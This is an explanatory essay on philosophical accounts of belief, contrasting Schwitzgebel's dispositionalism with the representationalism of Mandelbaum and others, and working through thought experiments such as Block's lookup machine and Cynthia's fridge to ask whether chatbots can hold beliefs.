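# Deep and superficial accounts of belief, and what each implies for chatbots

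## What belief is, and what makes an account of it deep or superficial

Belief, as philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word, is the state of taking a proposition to be true. Most beliefs are ordinary ones, such as that one has a head, that a mug is on the desk, or that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes to believe something. On one family of accounts, it is a matter of how a person tends to act, react and perhaps feel, while on the other it depends at least partly on the internal machinery that produces those actions and reactions. The dispute now has practical relevance because of chatbots, the conversational systems built on large language models. A chatbot will state that Paris is the capital of France and use the fact in planning a train journey, but its internal workings differ greatly from a person's. Whether it believes anything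 about Paris depends both on facts about chatbots and on which account of belief is right.

Suppose Cynthia believes that there is beer in her fridge. If she wants a beer, she walks to the kitchen. If a guest asks whether she has any, she says yes. If she opens the fridge and finds only milk, she is surprised. She doesn't have to be thinking about beer to have this belief, and she keeps it while she works and sleeps. She also doesn't have to be certain that the beer is there.

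Cynthia's belief is an attitude to a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition in English and German. People can take other attitudes to a proposition too. Cynthia's flatmate may hope or doubt that there is beer in the fridge.

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if certain conditions arise. Glass tends to break if struck, and a glass has this tendency even if nobody ever strikes it. Dispositions have exceptions. Cynthia will not fetch a beer if she has just broken her leg or sworn off drink. Philosophers allow for this by saying that a disposition shows itself only when other things are equal.

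A representation is something that stands for a state of affairs, as a mark on a map stands for a mountain. Many philosophers think that minds contain representations. On this view, when Cynthia put the bottles away, her memory stored a representation that there is beer in the fridge, and she retrieves it when the guest asks. But representations may not be enough for belief. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske holds that the magnets represent the direction of safer water, but that the bacteria have no beliefs because they lack a rich set of representational systems and cannot learn by association.

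### Where the surface lies

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defines superficialism about a property as the view that readily observed facts about a thing entirely determine whether it has the property. "Determine" here means "constitute", as having three straight sides constitutes being a triangle. A perfect correlation between the observed facts and the property is not enough. Even if everyone with measles had the rash and nobody else did, the rash would only be a sign of the disease.

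Schwitzgebel uses cats to show that we can choose which facts count as part of the surface. Someone might hold that anything that looks and acts enough like a cat is a cat, including a good enough robot. If the surface also includes the internal organs, the robot fails, but an organ-for-organ copy of a cat would pass, whatever its DNA. A biologist might also require cat DNA, or descent from earlier cats. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) imagines an animal that matches a cat molecule for molecule but formed from loose matter by freak chance. It has the right DNA but no ancestors, so an account that requires the right evolutionary history excludes it.

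"Deep" and "superficial" are therefore relative terms. An account of a property is deep, relative to a chosen set of surface facts, if it identifies the property with something beneath those facts that explains them. For belief, the surface facts usually exclude facts about the brain and the low-level details of how a mind processes information. An account on which surface facts alone settle what someone believes is superficial (some authors say "shallow"), and one on which deeper facts at least partly settle it is deep. "Superficial" is not a criticism; Schwitzgebel applies it to his own view.

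### Five positions, from the surface down

Behaviourists count the fewest kinds of facts as relevant to belief. They consider only outward behaviour, actual and potential, including speech. Gilbert Ryle, author of *The Concept of Mind* (1949), is usually associated with this position, though it fits him loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him as arguably a liberal dispositionalist, a position that comes two steps further down. Behaviourists can differ over which behaviour matters, and this makes a large difference for chatbots. Schwitzgebel points out that if believing requires tendencies to move about in the physical world that people share, a robot might believe things but a purely text-based model never could. If verbal tendencies are enough, a text-based model might believe things too.

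Interpretationists, chiefly Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has the beliefs that best explain and predict its behaviour as roughly rational. Interpretation is still based on behaviour and its surroundings, but no single behavioural tendency has to correspond to any single belief. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what will happen. Physics is enough to predict a diver's path through the air. Knowing what hearts are for is enough to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. To predict that a woman will board up her windows and stock up on food, it helps to suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming. Dennett calls this last method the intentional stance, and he holds that having beliefs is just behaving in complex patterns that the intentional stance captures simply and the other methods do not. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated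 chess program would therefore have beliefs. Davidson imagined an observer trying to interpret a being whose language is wholly unfamiliar. The observer can make progress only by attributing beliefs and desires to the being, and for Davidson a believer is a being that could in principle be successfully interpreted in this way. Both men allowed that two incompatible interpretations might fit equally well, and that no further fact would then settle which was correct.

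Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to have the pattern of dispositions typical of those who believe it. Schwitzgebel's version, liberal dispositionalism, counts dispositions to feel and to infer as well as dispositions to behave. In his example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think a little less of a friend's taste when the friend turns up in a pair. No finite list covers the whole pattern, which even includes choosing to wear them to repel a suitor. Schwitzgebel compares believing to having a personality trait. Being an extravert is nothing more than tending to enjoy parties, talk a good deal, seek out new people and so on, whatever in the brain produces those tendencies.

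Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to infer in his account without making belief depend on inner machinery. He defines the inner steps by the behaviour and experience they lead to, so a full description could in principle leave them out. He does not leave out experience, and for him an entity with all the right behaviour but no experience would be at best a mixed case. Since a pattern can fit well or badly, he also allows for in-between belief, where it is not quite right either to say that someone believes something or to deny it. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) gives the example of the surname of his college roommate's best friend, which he could at first recall, later only recognise, and eventually neither recall nor recognise.

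Representationalism is a deep account of belief. It holds that believing something requires an internal representation with that content playing the right causal role. Jerry Fodor, the best-known representationalist, took these representations to be sentences in a "language of thought", an inner code common to the whole species; others think that some of them work more like maps. The causal role separates belief from the other attitudes, since the same representation could serve a belief, a hope or a desire. Philosophers often picture this difference as whether a sentence sits in the "belief box" or the "desire box". Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, dislike the image because it suggests that all beliefs are stored in one place. They take the boxes to stand for different relations to a representation, which leaves open how memory is organized. They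 think that people keep beliefs in several separate stores, whose contents may contradict one another.

Philosophers differ on how to determine the right causal role. Some take it from platitudes that everybody knows, such as that a person who sees an elephant grazing in front of her will believe there is an elephant in front of her. Psychofunctionalists leave it to science. They hold that belief is whatever state obeys the laws of belief that cognitive science discovers. Porot and Mandelbaum's *The Science of Belief* compares this to discovering what gold is. Laypeople pick out gold by its obvious properties, and chemists then find out whether the samples share an underlying nature and what it is. Everyday talk about belief likewise gives researchers a place to start, and what they learn about how people acquire, store and revise beliefs may be surprising.

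Psychofunctionalism comes last because its test for belief may be the furthest from anything an ordinary observer would notice. It is compatible with representationalism, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold both. In their theory, which they call deep, beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and the laws of acquisition, storage and change determine which relations count as beliefs. Functionalism in the broad sense, the idea that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, belongs to neither the deep nor the superficial camp, and philosophers as far apart as Fodor and Dennett have accepted versions of it.

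### The four commitments of strong representationalism

Representationalists differ in how much they claim about the mechanisms underlying belief. Schwitzgebel set out the strong form of the view in a blog post, *Industrial-Grade Realism about Beliefs That P* (2019), and refined the wording in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025). There he calls it "industrial-strength representationalism" and associates it with Fodor and Mandelbaum. He labels its four commitments presence, discreteness, kinematics and specificity.

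Presence means that someone who believes something ordinarily has a representation with that very content somewhere in the mind. If Cynthia believes that there are four bottles of lager in the fridge door, she has a representation with exactly that content. "Ordinarily" allows for tacit beliefs, such as her belief that the fridge holds fewer than a hundred bottles, which she has never stored but can derive at once from what she has stored. Discreteness means that, apart from brief or rare exceptions, a representation is either fully present or absent.

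Kinematics is the claim that beliefs and desires have their effects because of what they are about. Cynthia's belief about the lager and her desire for a drink together cause her to go to the kitchen, and in inference, beliefs cause new beliefs in the same way. Specificity is the further claim that, on any given occasion, particular beliefs are the causes and others with similar content are not. If that is right, there is a fact about whether Cynthia got up because she retrieved "there is lager in the fridge door" or because she retrieved "there is beer in the fridge".

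Schwitzgebel opposes representationalism, but Mandelbaum replied in the comments under the 2019 post that his description of its commitments was fair. Mandelbaum had only small objections, about kinematics and specificity. He thinks that rational action can arise in many ways, and that beliefs might drive behaviour without any help from desires. Schwitzgebel had offered representationalists a choice between standing by this architecture, which he considers old-fashioned, and retreating to something looser, and Mandelbaum was inclined to stand by it.

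A deep account need not include all four commitments. Someone could hold that belief depends on internal structure but expect that structure to be graded, spread out and hard to put into words. If researchers looked inside a chatbot and found that its information about Paris came in degrees, with no point at which a representation was either present or absent, that would count against the chatbot having beliefs on the strong view, but might not on a weaker one.

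### Behaviour as evidence and behaviour as belief

Both sides study behaviour, but they disagree about whether it helps to make up the belief or is only evidence of it. In *Superficialism about Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2020) imagines asking a woman called Alyssa for the capital of California and getting the answer "Chicago". A representationalist would say that she has a representation in memory with the content that Chicago is the capital of California, and that the question caused her to retrieve it. Her answer is then evidence of that stored representation. A dispositionalist would say that her answer belongs to a wider pattern in how she acts and reacts, and that believing Chicago is the capital consists in having that pattern.

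Alyssa might have misheard or been joking, so one answer does not establish a pattern. The dispositionalist therefore also has to gather evidence, and can also be wrong. But suppose somebody knew everything about how Alyssa would act, feel and reason in every relevant situation. The dispositionalist would say there was nothing left to find out about what she believes, while the representationalist would still want to know what is in her memory.

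Superficialists can accept that such representations exist. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel (2022) allows that a stored representation might be what explains why a person acts like someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. He denies only that she believes it *in virtue of* the representation. He also grants that the disagreement may be minor for ordinary people, in whom the dispositions and the representations occur together. Mandelbaum wrote in the comments under Schwitzgebel's 2019 post that he does not much care about defining belief. He wants to know whether some state in cognitive science resembles the everyday notion closely enough to explain why everyday talk of belief works as well as it does.

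A chatbot's dispositions and representations may not go together, so the choice of account affects how strongly an experiment counts as evidence of belief. On a superficial account, a measurement inside the model is evidence of belief only insofar as it helps predict how the chatbot would respond in untested situations. On a deep account, the responses are indirect evidence of belief, and the measurement is more direct.

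### What a chatbot is

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes what is likely to come next. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the steps in *Understanding Large Language Models*. The program cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words; a common method cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". It converts each token into a list of numbers, and a series of layers then adjusts each list based on the text before it. The numbers for "bat" might at first represent features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" appeared earlier. The program then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same question can get different answers, and a chatbot's disposition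 to give an answer is often a matter of how likely that answer is.

A large model has billions of weights, the numbers that determine how its layers make their adjustments. During training, the model predicts the next token over vast amounts of text, and an automatic procedure changes the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The weights normally stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a particular text, and they differ for every text. Whatever a model has retained about Paris from its training is somewhere in the weights. When the model is asked about Paris, that information can affect the answer only by affecting the activations.

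The context window is the text that the model can process at once. In a conversation, it typically holds what both parties have written so far. When a chatbot brings up the user's name after ten minutes, it is usually processing a transcript that still contains the name, and its weights have not changed since the conversation began.

A model with only this training continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers fine-tune it on examples of replies that follow a user's instructions. They also have people rate its outputs, and adjust the weights so that it produces the preferred sort more consistently. They train many recent models to write out steps of reasoning before answering, too. After this training, a chatbot answers as a fairly steady character, usually a helpful assistant with a name, though the same weights can produce text in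 other voices.

This description doesn't settle whether a chatbot believes things. A chatbot clearly has dispositions to produce text, but a superficialist has to ask whether they form the right pattern and, on the liberal version, whether any experience accompanies them. A representationalist has to ask whether the weights and activations contain representations that function as beliefs. In his 2019 comments, Mandelbaum thought that deep learning, the general technique behind these models, fit poorly with a language of thought, but he passed on Quilty-Dunn's caution that it is hard to know what such a system ends up representing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief considers the same possibility. Artificial systems used to count as believers only for philosophers with a sufficiently dispositional view, but if language models represent things in complex enough ways,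 they might count as believers under a wider range of theories.

"Deep" also has other meanings in work on language models. In "deep learning" it refers to the many layers of a network. In experiments that plant false facts in a model, "belief depth" means how thoroughly the model holds a fact, for example whether it sticks to the fact under challenge and applies it to related questions. Researchers can test much of that by behaviour alone. They could therefore show that a planted fact has great belief depth without showing anything about the model's internal structure, and a superficialist could accept the result.

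## Thought experiments and conceptual arguments

Cynthia has both a tendency to act as if there is beer in the fridge and whatever her memory holds about the beer, so observing her can't settle which of the two makes her count as believing it. Philosophers try to separate them by imagining beings that have one without the other. They also check whether either account has consequences too strange to accept.

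### The alien and its opposite

Schwitzgebel opens his defence of superficialism with an alien that snoops on our internet. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils, and exclaims in its own language, using a noun it regularly uses around plaid dungarees and an adjective it uses for things it finds ugly. It wouldn't buy a pair, except perhaps as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who chooses to wear them. It also feels and concludes what a person who hates dungarees would. But the machinery that produces these feelings and conclusions is as different from ours as it could be. Schwitzgebel thinks most of us would naturally say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

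He then reverses the case, imagining a being as much like us as possible in its low-level architecture but with none of the dispositions. It would happily buy plaid dungarees, thinks no worse of people who wear them, and feels no urge to agree when a friend calls them hideous. It also isn't suppressing its opinion, as an actor might while preparing to play someone who loves them. Schwitzgebel says that this being does not find plaid dungarees hideous, whatever its architecture.

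Neither case counts against every deep account. The alien has to recognise dungarees in an advertisement, joke about them and draw conclusions about the people who wear them. A representationalist can say that no creature could do all this unless something inside it stood for dungarees and something else for ugliness. The alien would then have representations in an unfamiliar format, and could count as a believer. The case is a bigger problem for psychofunctionalists. They hold that belief is whatever obeys the laws that psychologists discover in people, so if the alien's states obey different laws, it has no beliefs. The reversed case counts only against the view that having the right representation is enough for belief. Most representationalists also require the representation to play the right causal role, and a representation that never affects what the being does, feels or infers hardly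 plays that role.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also distrust the method. They grant that everyday judgements about who believes what may be superficial, but deny that belief itself must therefore be superficial. On their approach, a judgement about an imaginary alien is at most evidence of how people use the word "believe", and scientific findings about belief may override it.

### What the word is for

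Schwitzgebel has a second argument, which relies less on intuition. Suppose we reserved "belief" for beings with a humanlike architecture, and invented the word "schmelief" for those who act, feel and infer just as believers do but have a different architecture. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. Anyone choosing a birthday present for either of them needs to know to avoid plaid dungarees. We would soon want a third word for what the two friends have in common, and Schwitzgebel suggests "lululieve". We would use it more than the other two, and it would be the only one we could apply to a new acquaintance whose architecture we had not examined. He concludes that lululieving is what we meant by "believing" all along, or what we should have meant.

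This shows that a word for the shared pattern would be useful, but the narrower word might be useful too. Jewellers sell two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, as "jade", while geologists distinguish them because they care what the stones are made of. Similarly, if Trina and Jordan forgot things in different ways, or changed their minds under different kinds of pressure, a psychologist would find it useful to distinguish belief from schmelief.

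Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, says that which concept of belief we adopt is partly up to us. No reasonable concept of a person would include coffee mugs, but a foetus, a conscious robot or an enhanced chimpanzee might count as a person on some reasonable criteria and not on others, so we have to decide which concept serves us best. He thinks that "belief" has open cases too. If he is right, the disagreement about chatbots is partly about which concept to adopt. Someone who wants to predict what a chatbot will tell a customer has reason to prefer a superficial concept, while an engineer who wants to know why it will say that may get more from a deep one.

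He also thinks the superficial concept is better for science. Research into human cognitive architecture yields a science of humans, or perhaps of mammals. A general account of belief should also cover aliens and future conscious machines, if there are any, so it should not depend too closely on how people work. He thinks even a sceptic about AI belief should not reject the idea simply because an AI's architecture differs from a human's.

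### Whether beliefs resemble personality traits

These arguments are modeled on Schwitzgebel's comparison of belief with personality traits. Even if psychologists found the neural basis of extraversion in humans, a being with the same tendencies and a different brain would be just as extraverted. Personality psychologists study patterns of disposition, and their work is generally considered scientific.

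Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that the comparison between beliefs and character traits fails. Greedy or short-tempered people have a definite way of behaving, but a belief has no typical behaviour of its own, because what people do with it depends on everything else in their minds. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates was certain that his did and drank it. Someone who believes it is half past six in the morning may leap out of bed to catch a train or pull the duvet back up. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge could pour it away, or even move out because they think alcohol has contaminated their home. Moore and Botterill think philosophers have been misled by examples in which most people happen to want the same things.

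Moore and Botterill add that many beliefs have hardly any connection with action. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will typically say so when asked, if they want to be informative, but it's hard to name anything else they would typically do. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are stored information, which people use in different ways depending on their other attitudes and their situation. They compare defining a belief by its effects on behaviour to defining the distance between two towns by how long the journey takes on each form of transport.

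Schwitzgebel can answer part of this objection. His dispositions hold only under certain conditions, and the pattern for finding dungarees hideous already includes wearing them to repel a suitor. By the same reasoning, the pattern for believing that a cup contains hemlock would include drinking from it if one has decided to die by poison. He accepts that nobody could write out the whole list, and thinks it enough that ordinary people can recognise a new item when they meet one. But Moore and Botterill could ask how people do this. Presumably people know what the belief is about and work out what someone with that information would do, given various desires. The content of the belief then seems to determine what belongs on the list, and a representationalist will say that the person has that content because of a stored representation. A dispositionalist has to say that content is only our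 way of describing the pattern.

If the only disposition typical of believing that Napoleon died on St Helena is a tendency to say so when one wants to be informative, a chatbot that produces only text could show nearly all of the relevant behaviour. On a behaviourist or interpretationist account, it would then be much easier for a chatbot to have historical beliefs than beliefs about what is in a fridge. On Moore and Botterill's account, the same answers would be evidence of stored information, but to have the belief, the chatbot would still need a state that interacts with its other states as beliefs do.

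### Feelings and zombies

Most of the dispositions in these examples involve behaviour, but liberal dispositionalism also counts feelings. Schwitzgebel includes them because they are part of what we want to know when we ask what someone believes. A man who wonders whether his friend likes his new boyfriend's dungarees wants to know what she thinks privately as well as what she will say. Schwitzgebel thinks a definition of belief would miss much of the point of having the word if it left out surprise, doubt, inner speech and worry about what might happen.

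Schwitzgebel checks this against cases in which behaviour and experience do not match. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but has no conscious experience. He expects people to disagree about whether zombies have beliefs. People should be more reluctant to attribute the belief that dungarees are hideous to someone who says so and avoids them but, on seeing a pair, feels a secret delight or experiences only the sound of a trumpet.

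Experience can also occur without behaviour. If the person is paralysed, the missing behaviour has an excuse, and most people would still attribute the belief. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined a more extreme case, "weather watchers", creatures that cannot move but have thoughts and feelings about the weather. If there is no excuse, and someone feels passionately sure of a claim but has no inclination to assert it or act on it, Schwitzgebel expects our intuitions to diverge or fail. He thinks we attribute belief when all the dispositions are present, deny it when they are all missing, and hesitate when they are mixed, as liberal dispositionalism implies.

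A representationalist can explain the hesitation differently. Moore and Botterill accept that a belief can have immediate and strong effects on feeling, as when someone reaches for a wallet and finds it gone. But they regard the feeling as an effect of the belief, not part of it. On this view, one can say that secret delight makes us hesitate because it is evidence that the person lacks the belief. If we knew what was in the person's memory, we would have no reason to hesitate. A zombie with the right representations in the right roles would therefore have beliefs.

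Philosophers therefore divide differently over the zombie than over the alien. Behaviourists and many representationalists can both call the zombie a believer, though for different reasons, while Schwitzgebel thinks it could be at most an in-between case. The same would go for a chatbot with perfect behaviour and no experience. But he has no strong objection to a version of superficialism that counts only behaviour, and his main aim is to exclude architecture from the criteria for belief.

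### A machine that looks up its replies

Accounts of belief that leave out internal architecture have an awkward consequence. Schwitzgebel imagines a solid balsa wood object that always behaves outwardly just like someone who believes plaid dungarees are hideous. Behaviourists and interpretationists have to say that the object believes this too. Such an object is physically impossible, but the objection still applies, because superficialism is a claim about what belief consists in, and such a claim should hold for anything we can coherently describe.

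The philosopher Ned Block designed a more detailed case of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued against the idea behind the Turing test, that a machine is intelligent if it can hold a sensible typed conversation on any subject. Block supposes that the test lasts a fixed time, such as an hour, so only a finite number of typed conversations can fit into it. Programmers list every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout, and store the list in the machine.

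Each time the judge types a message, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with exactly the same exchange so far, and prints the next line. If the judge asks what the capital of France is, the machine prints "Paris". If the judge then asks how to get there from Lyon, the machine finds a stored conversation with both questions in that order and prints a sensible answer about trains. It only matches text against other text, and never works anything out.

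Block thought that such a machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence in the conversation belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it. A deep theorist can similarly argue that the machine behaves as if it believed that Paris is the capital of France but has no such belief, so belief cannot consist in behaviour. However, Block ruled out only one kind of processing and did not require an intelligent being to process information as humans do, so someone could accept his argument and still regard Schwitzgebel's alien as a believer.

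An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine, but like the balsa wood, it only has to be describable. Suppose that a judge sends twenty messages, and that there are a million sensible things to type each time. The machine then needs replies for 10<sup>120</sup> possible series of messages, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. This is a good reason to treat flexible conversation as evidence of something more than a table. It may also be a reason to distrust our intuitions about the machine, since anyone who thinks of it as a large jukebox is imagining something else.

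Another answer is that the machine has too few of the relevant dispositions. It can converse for only an hour, and it cannot walk to a fridge. This answer works against the machine Block described, but we can imagine a table long enough for a lifetime of conversation, and a larger one that pairs every possible history of camera images with a movement of a robot's limbs. Neither extension makes the processing more intelligent.

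Liberal dispositionalists have an answer that behaviourists lack. Presumably a machine that looks up strings in a table has no experience. On Schwitzgebel's account it would then be at best an in-between case, and he can agree that it doesn't really believe anything about Paris without mentioning its architecture. But this answer depends entirely on the machine's lack of experience. If someone stipulates that the machine also has the right feelings, Schwitzgebel must call it a believer, as he does the alien. He also uses "belief*" for a state with the behavioural profile of belief, leaving open whether it involves consciousness. A large enough table could have beliefs* as good as anyone's. A superficialist who accepts this can say that Block's intuition was about something other than belief, such as understanding or consciousness.

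A chatbot cannot work the way Block's machine does, because even trillions of weights could not store 10<sup>120</sup> conversations. A chatbot that copes with new conversations must therefore compute its replies instead of looking them up. For a deep theorist, this removes one reason to deny that the chatbot has beliefs, but leaves open whether the computation involves anything that functions as a belief. For a behaviourist, it doesn't matter whether a system computes its answers or looks them up, as long as the answers are the same.

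### A billion beliefs about beer

Deep accounts also have consequences that are hard to accept. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023, in print 2026) sets out three problems for strong representationalism: tacit belief, which is about which representations a person has stored; causal specification, which is about which of them cause a particular action; and indiscrete belief, which is about gradual change and in-between cases.

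*Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* illustrates the first of these with the example of Cynthia's fridge. She believes that there is beer in it, that there are at least three bottles of Lucky Lager in the door, that there is cheap beer in the kitchen, that there are about four bottled beers in the usual place, and so on. If such propositions can vary in nine ways, including location, price, brand, number and container, with ten options for each, there are 10<sup>9</sup>, or a billion, of them. Cynthia would agree to any of them if asked, and would be surprised to find it false. Yet if she had stored even one per cent of them, she would have ten million representations about the beer in her fridge alone, and she has beliefs about many other things.

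Representationalists noticed the difficulty in the late 1970s. Many answered that people store only a few core beliefs and that the rest are tacit. For example, Cynthia might store only the belief that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. She can then derive that there are fewer than five and, because she knows Lucky Lager is beer, that there is beer in the fridge.

Schwitzgebel thinks this makes it rare for people to store exactly what they believe, which was supposed to be the normal case. He also thinks it counts too much as belief. A number is divisible by three only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by three, since its digits add up to four. But until they add the digits, most people who know the rule have no belief about whether 112 is divisible by three, only a disposition to form one. Also, in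 standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a person with two conflicting beliefs would seem to believe everything tacitly.

A representationalist can reply to each of these. The strong version required a stored representation only in standard, non-tacit cases, so it is compatible with the finding that most beliefs are tacit, though it then covers less than it seemed to. To handle the example of 112, the representationalist needs a stricter limit on what counts as a swift derivation, and it is not obvious where to draw it. Contradictions do little harm if people keep conflicting beliefs in separate stores, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think they do, because people may never use both beliefs in one inference. Human inference also need not follow every rule in a logic textbook.

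The remaining issue is whether the distinction between core and tacit beliefs is real. Schwitzgebel says that it makes no practical difference, that ordinary people don't draw it, and that no evidence supports it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that response times could supply the evidence. Inference takes time, so people should be quicker to confirm what they have stored than what they have to derive. Someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets should agree to it faster than to the claim that there are fewer than 127. They limit this prediction to cases that are otherwise alike, because a person may take longer to retrieve a password from years ago than to work out whether the universe contains more atoms than there have been presidents called Bush.

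Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could isolate the effect, since people may respond faster to a question about beer than to one about Lucky Lager just because "beer" is the easier word. Experimenters can reduce this problem by matching sentences for length and familiarity. But a quick answer might still come from a well-practised inference, and a slow one from a memory that is hard to reach, so response times could support a claim about storage without settling it.

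The test doesn't work well for chatbots. A language model typically passes every token through the same number of layers, so it takes about as long to produce an easy answer as a hard one, unless it first writes out some reasoning. To distinguish what a model has stored from what it derives, researchers have to look at its activations or check whether it can answer without the written steps. A superficialist would care about the result only if it helped predict the model's other responses.

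### Which belief sends Cynthia to the kitchen

The problem of causal specification concerns why Cynthia gets up from the sofa and goes to the kitchen. Specificity requires a fact about which of her billion beliefs caused this. The candidates include "there is beer in the fridge", "there are at least three Lucky Lagers in the fridge" and "there is probably beer where my roommate puts it". She might have retrieved exactly one of them, or 37, or 814,406. Schwitzgebel imagines using a "brain-o-scope" to find out. He thinks that if someone explained that Cynthia got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge, it would be absurd to consult the instrument and reply that this was wrong, because she had really acted on a belief about Lucky Lager. He compares the search for the exact belief to looking for the one sentence that correctly states the cause of the First World War.

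One possible answer is that Cynthia has a single rich representation, something like a map of the kitchen with labels and probabilities, and that all the sentences describe parts of it. Schwitzgebel replies that a map contains much that its owner doesn't believe. A map that includes a triangle implies that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone who knows no geometry doesn't believe this just by having the map. A very rich representation would also be too large for working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Cynthia would have to use only part of it, which raises the question of which part. It is also hard to say where the map would stop, since the fridge is near the table, which came from Ikea, which is thirty miles west.

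A representationalist who accepts tacit belief can reduce the number of candidates. Tacit beliefs are not stored, so Cynthia cannot retrieve them, and only her few core beliefs could have sent her to the kitchen. This reply depends on there being a real difference between core and tacit beliefs. If there is, it no longer seems absurd that one belief about beer was active and another was not. The brain-o-scope would then add detail to the ordinary explanation without contradicting it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also have some evidence that the exact way people represent something matters. Card players sort a pack faster when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, though these are the same cards.

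Schwitzgebel's broader complaint is that strong representationalists commit to a particular architecture before the science has settled the question. In the comments under *Industrial-Grade Realism about Beliefs That P*, Mandelbaum answered that the science increasingly supported his view. He cited a dissertation by Nicolas Porot, which argued that many animals, including insects, have a language of thought. He also cited the growing use of probabilistic versions of the idea in models of human reasoning. Schwitzgebel was not convinced that the idea had revived. But he thought they both accepted that some thinking involves explicit representations of the kind Mandelbaum describes and some doesn't, and that they therefore disagreed partly about how much thinking involves them.

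### In-between belief

Strong representationalists also hold that a representation is normally either present or absent. Many ordinary cases seem less clear-cut. Moore and Botterill retell one about forgetting the name of an old university friend, Konstantin. After twenty years, one can still correct a slightly wrong version of his name, and after forty, one may need to pick it from a list. It doesn't seem right to say at any point that the belief about his name has just disappeared. On a dispositional account, there is no such point, because the person matches the pattern of dispositions less and less well.

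In other cases, people's words and reactions conflict. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but often act and react as if they were not. He holds that such a person judges the races to be equal at the moment of speaking, but is in between believing it and not believing it. The person may feel entirely certain that the races are equal, so being in between is different from being, say, seventy per cent sure.

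Schwitzgebel's most detailed example is Daniel, a graduate student in philosophy who insists that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as the well paid. Daniel argues for this with his uncle, tips generously and feels no doubt about it. But he spontaneously defers to doctors and engineers and not to waiters. He would think little of a well-dressed man interrupting a shop assistant who was serving a poorly dressed customer, but would find it rude if the poorly dressed man interrupted the well-dressed one. When he tells someone clearing tables at a diner that the job is just as valuable as writing philosophy, he sounds condescending. Schwitzgebel rejects what he calls "intellectualism", the view that Daniel's sincere endorsement is enough for belief, because he thinks how people live matters more than what they endorse. Whether we accept intellectualism would affect how we judge a chatbot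 that reliably affirms a principle and then ignores it while carrying out a task, though an intellectualist would also ask whether the chatbot could affirm anything sincerely.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that these examples are unclear only because philosophers have described them too briefly. They separate storage from access. Konstantin's name may still be in memory after it has become hard to retrieve. Stored representations can vary in how many mental processes can use them, how much effort they take to retrieve, and how much they influence behaviour. The representation can therefore be wholly present even though the person's performance declines gradually. Tests of recall and recognition under different conditions could show where the difficulty lies.

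Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum again appeal to separate stores of belief, an idea known as fragmentation, to explain conflicts between words and reactions. The philosopher David Lewis once noticed that he had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could hold these inconsistent beliefs because he didn't use all three together. Similarly, someone may have an egalitarian belief in a store that speech and conscious planning draw on, and a racist belief in another that affects quick reactions, such as crossing the road to avoid somebody. Schwitzgebel has asked what we gain by saying that such a person believes both a proposition and its negation, once we have described how the person behaves. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that the contradictory beliefs explain the behaviour.

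Moore and Botterill agree, and add that calling all of these people in-between believers hides differences between them. The example of Konstantin's name is a matter of access. A man who believes in God during a sermon but not in a seminar has contradictory beliefs. A commuter called Ben reads that a bridge has closed, complains to his wife and plans another route, but drives to the bridge the next morning. He may have an old belief that still guides him when he is half asleep, or he may just be following a habit.

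This is a strong reply to the charge that representationalists cannot explain the cases, but it is less effective against the claim that belief itself has in-between cases. Moore and Botterill say that having a representation does not settle what a person really believes, and that the answer may be vague even when the facts about storage are not. If so, whether the ordinary word "believes" applies seems to depend on something other than storage, as Schwitzgebel maintains. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum avoid this conclusion by giving up the ordinary word. They expect everyday yes-or-no judgements about belief to fail in many cases, and look to science to determine which beliefs a person has.

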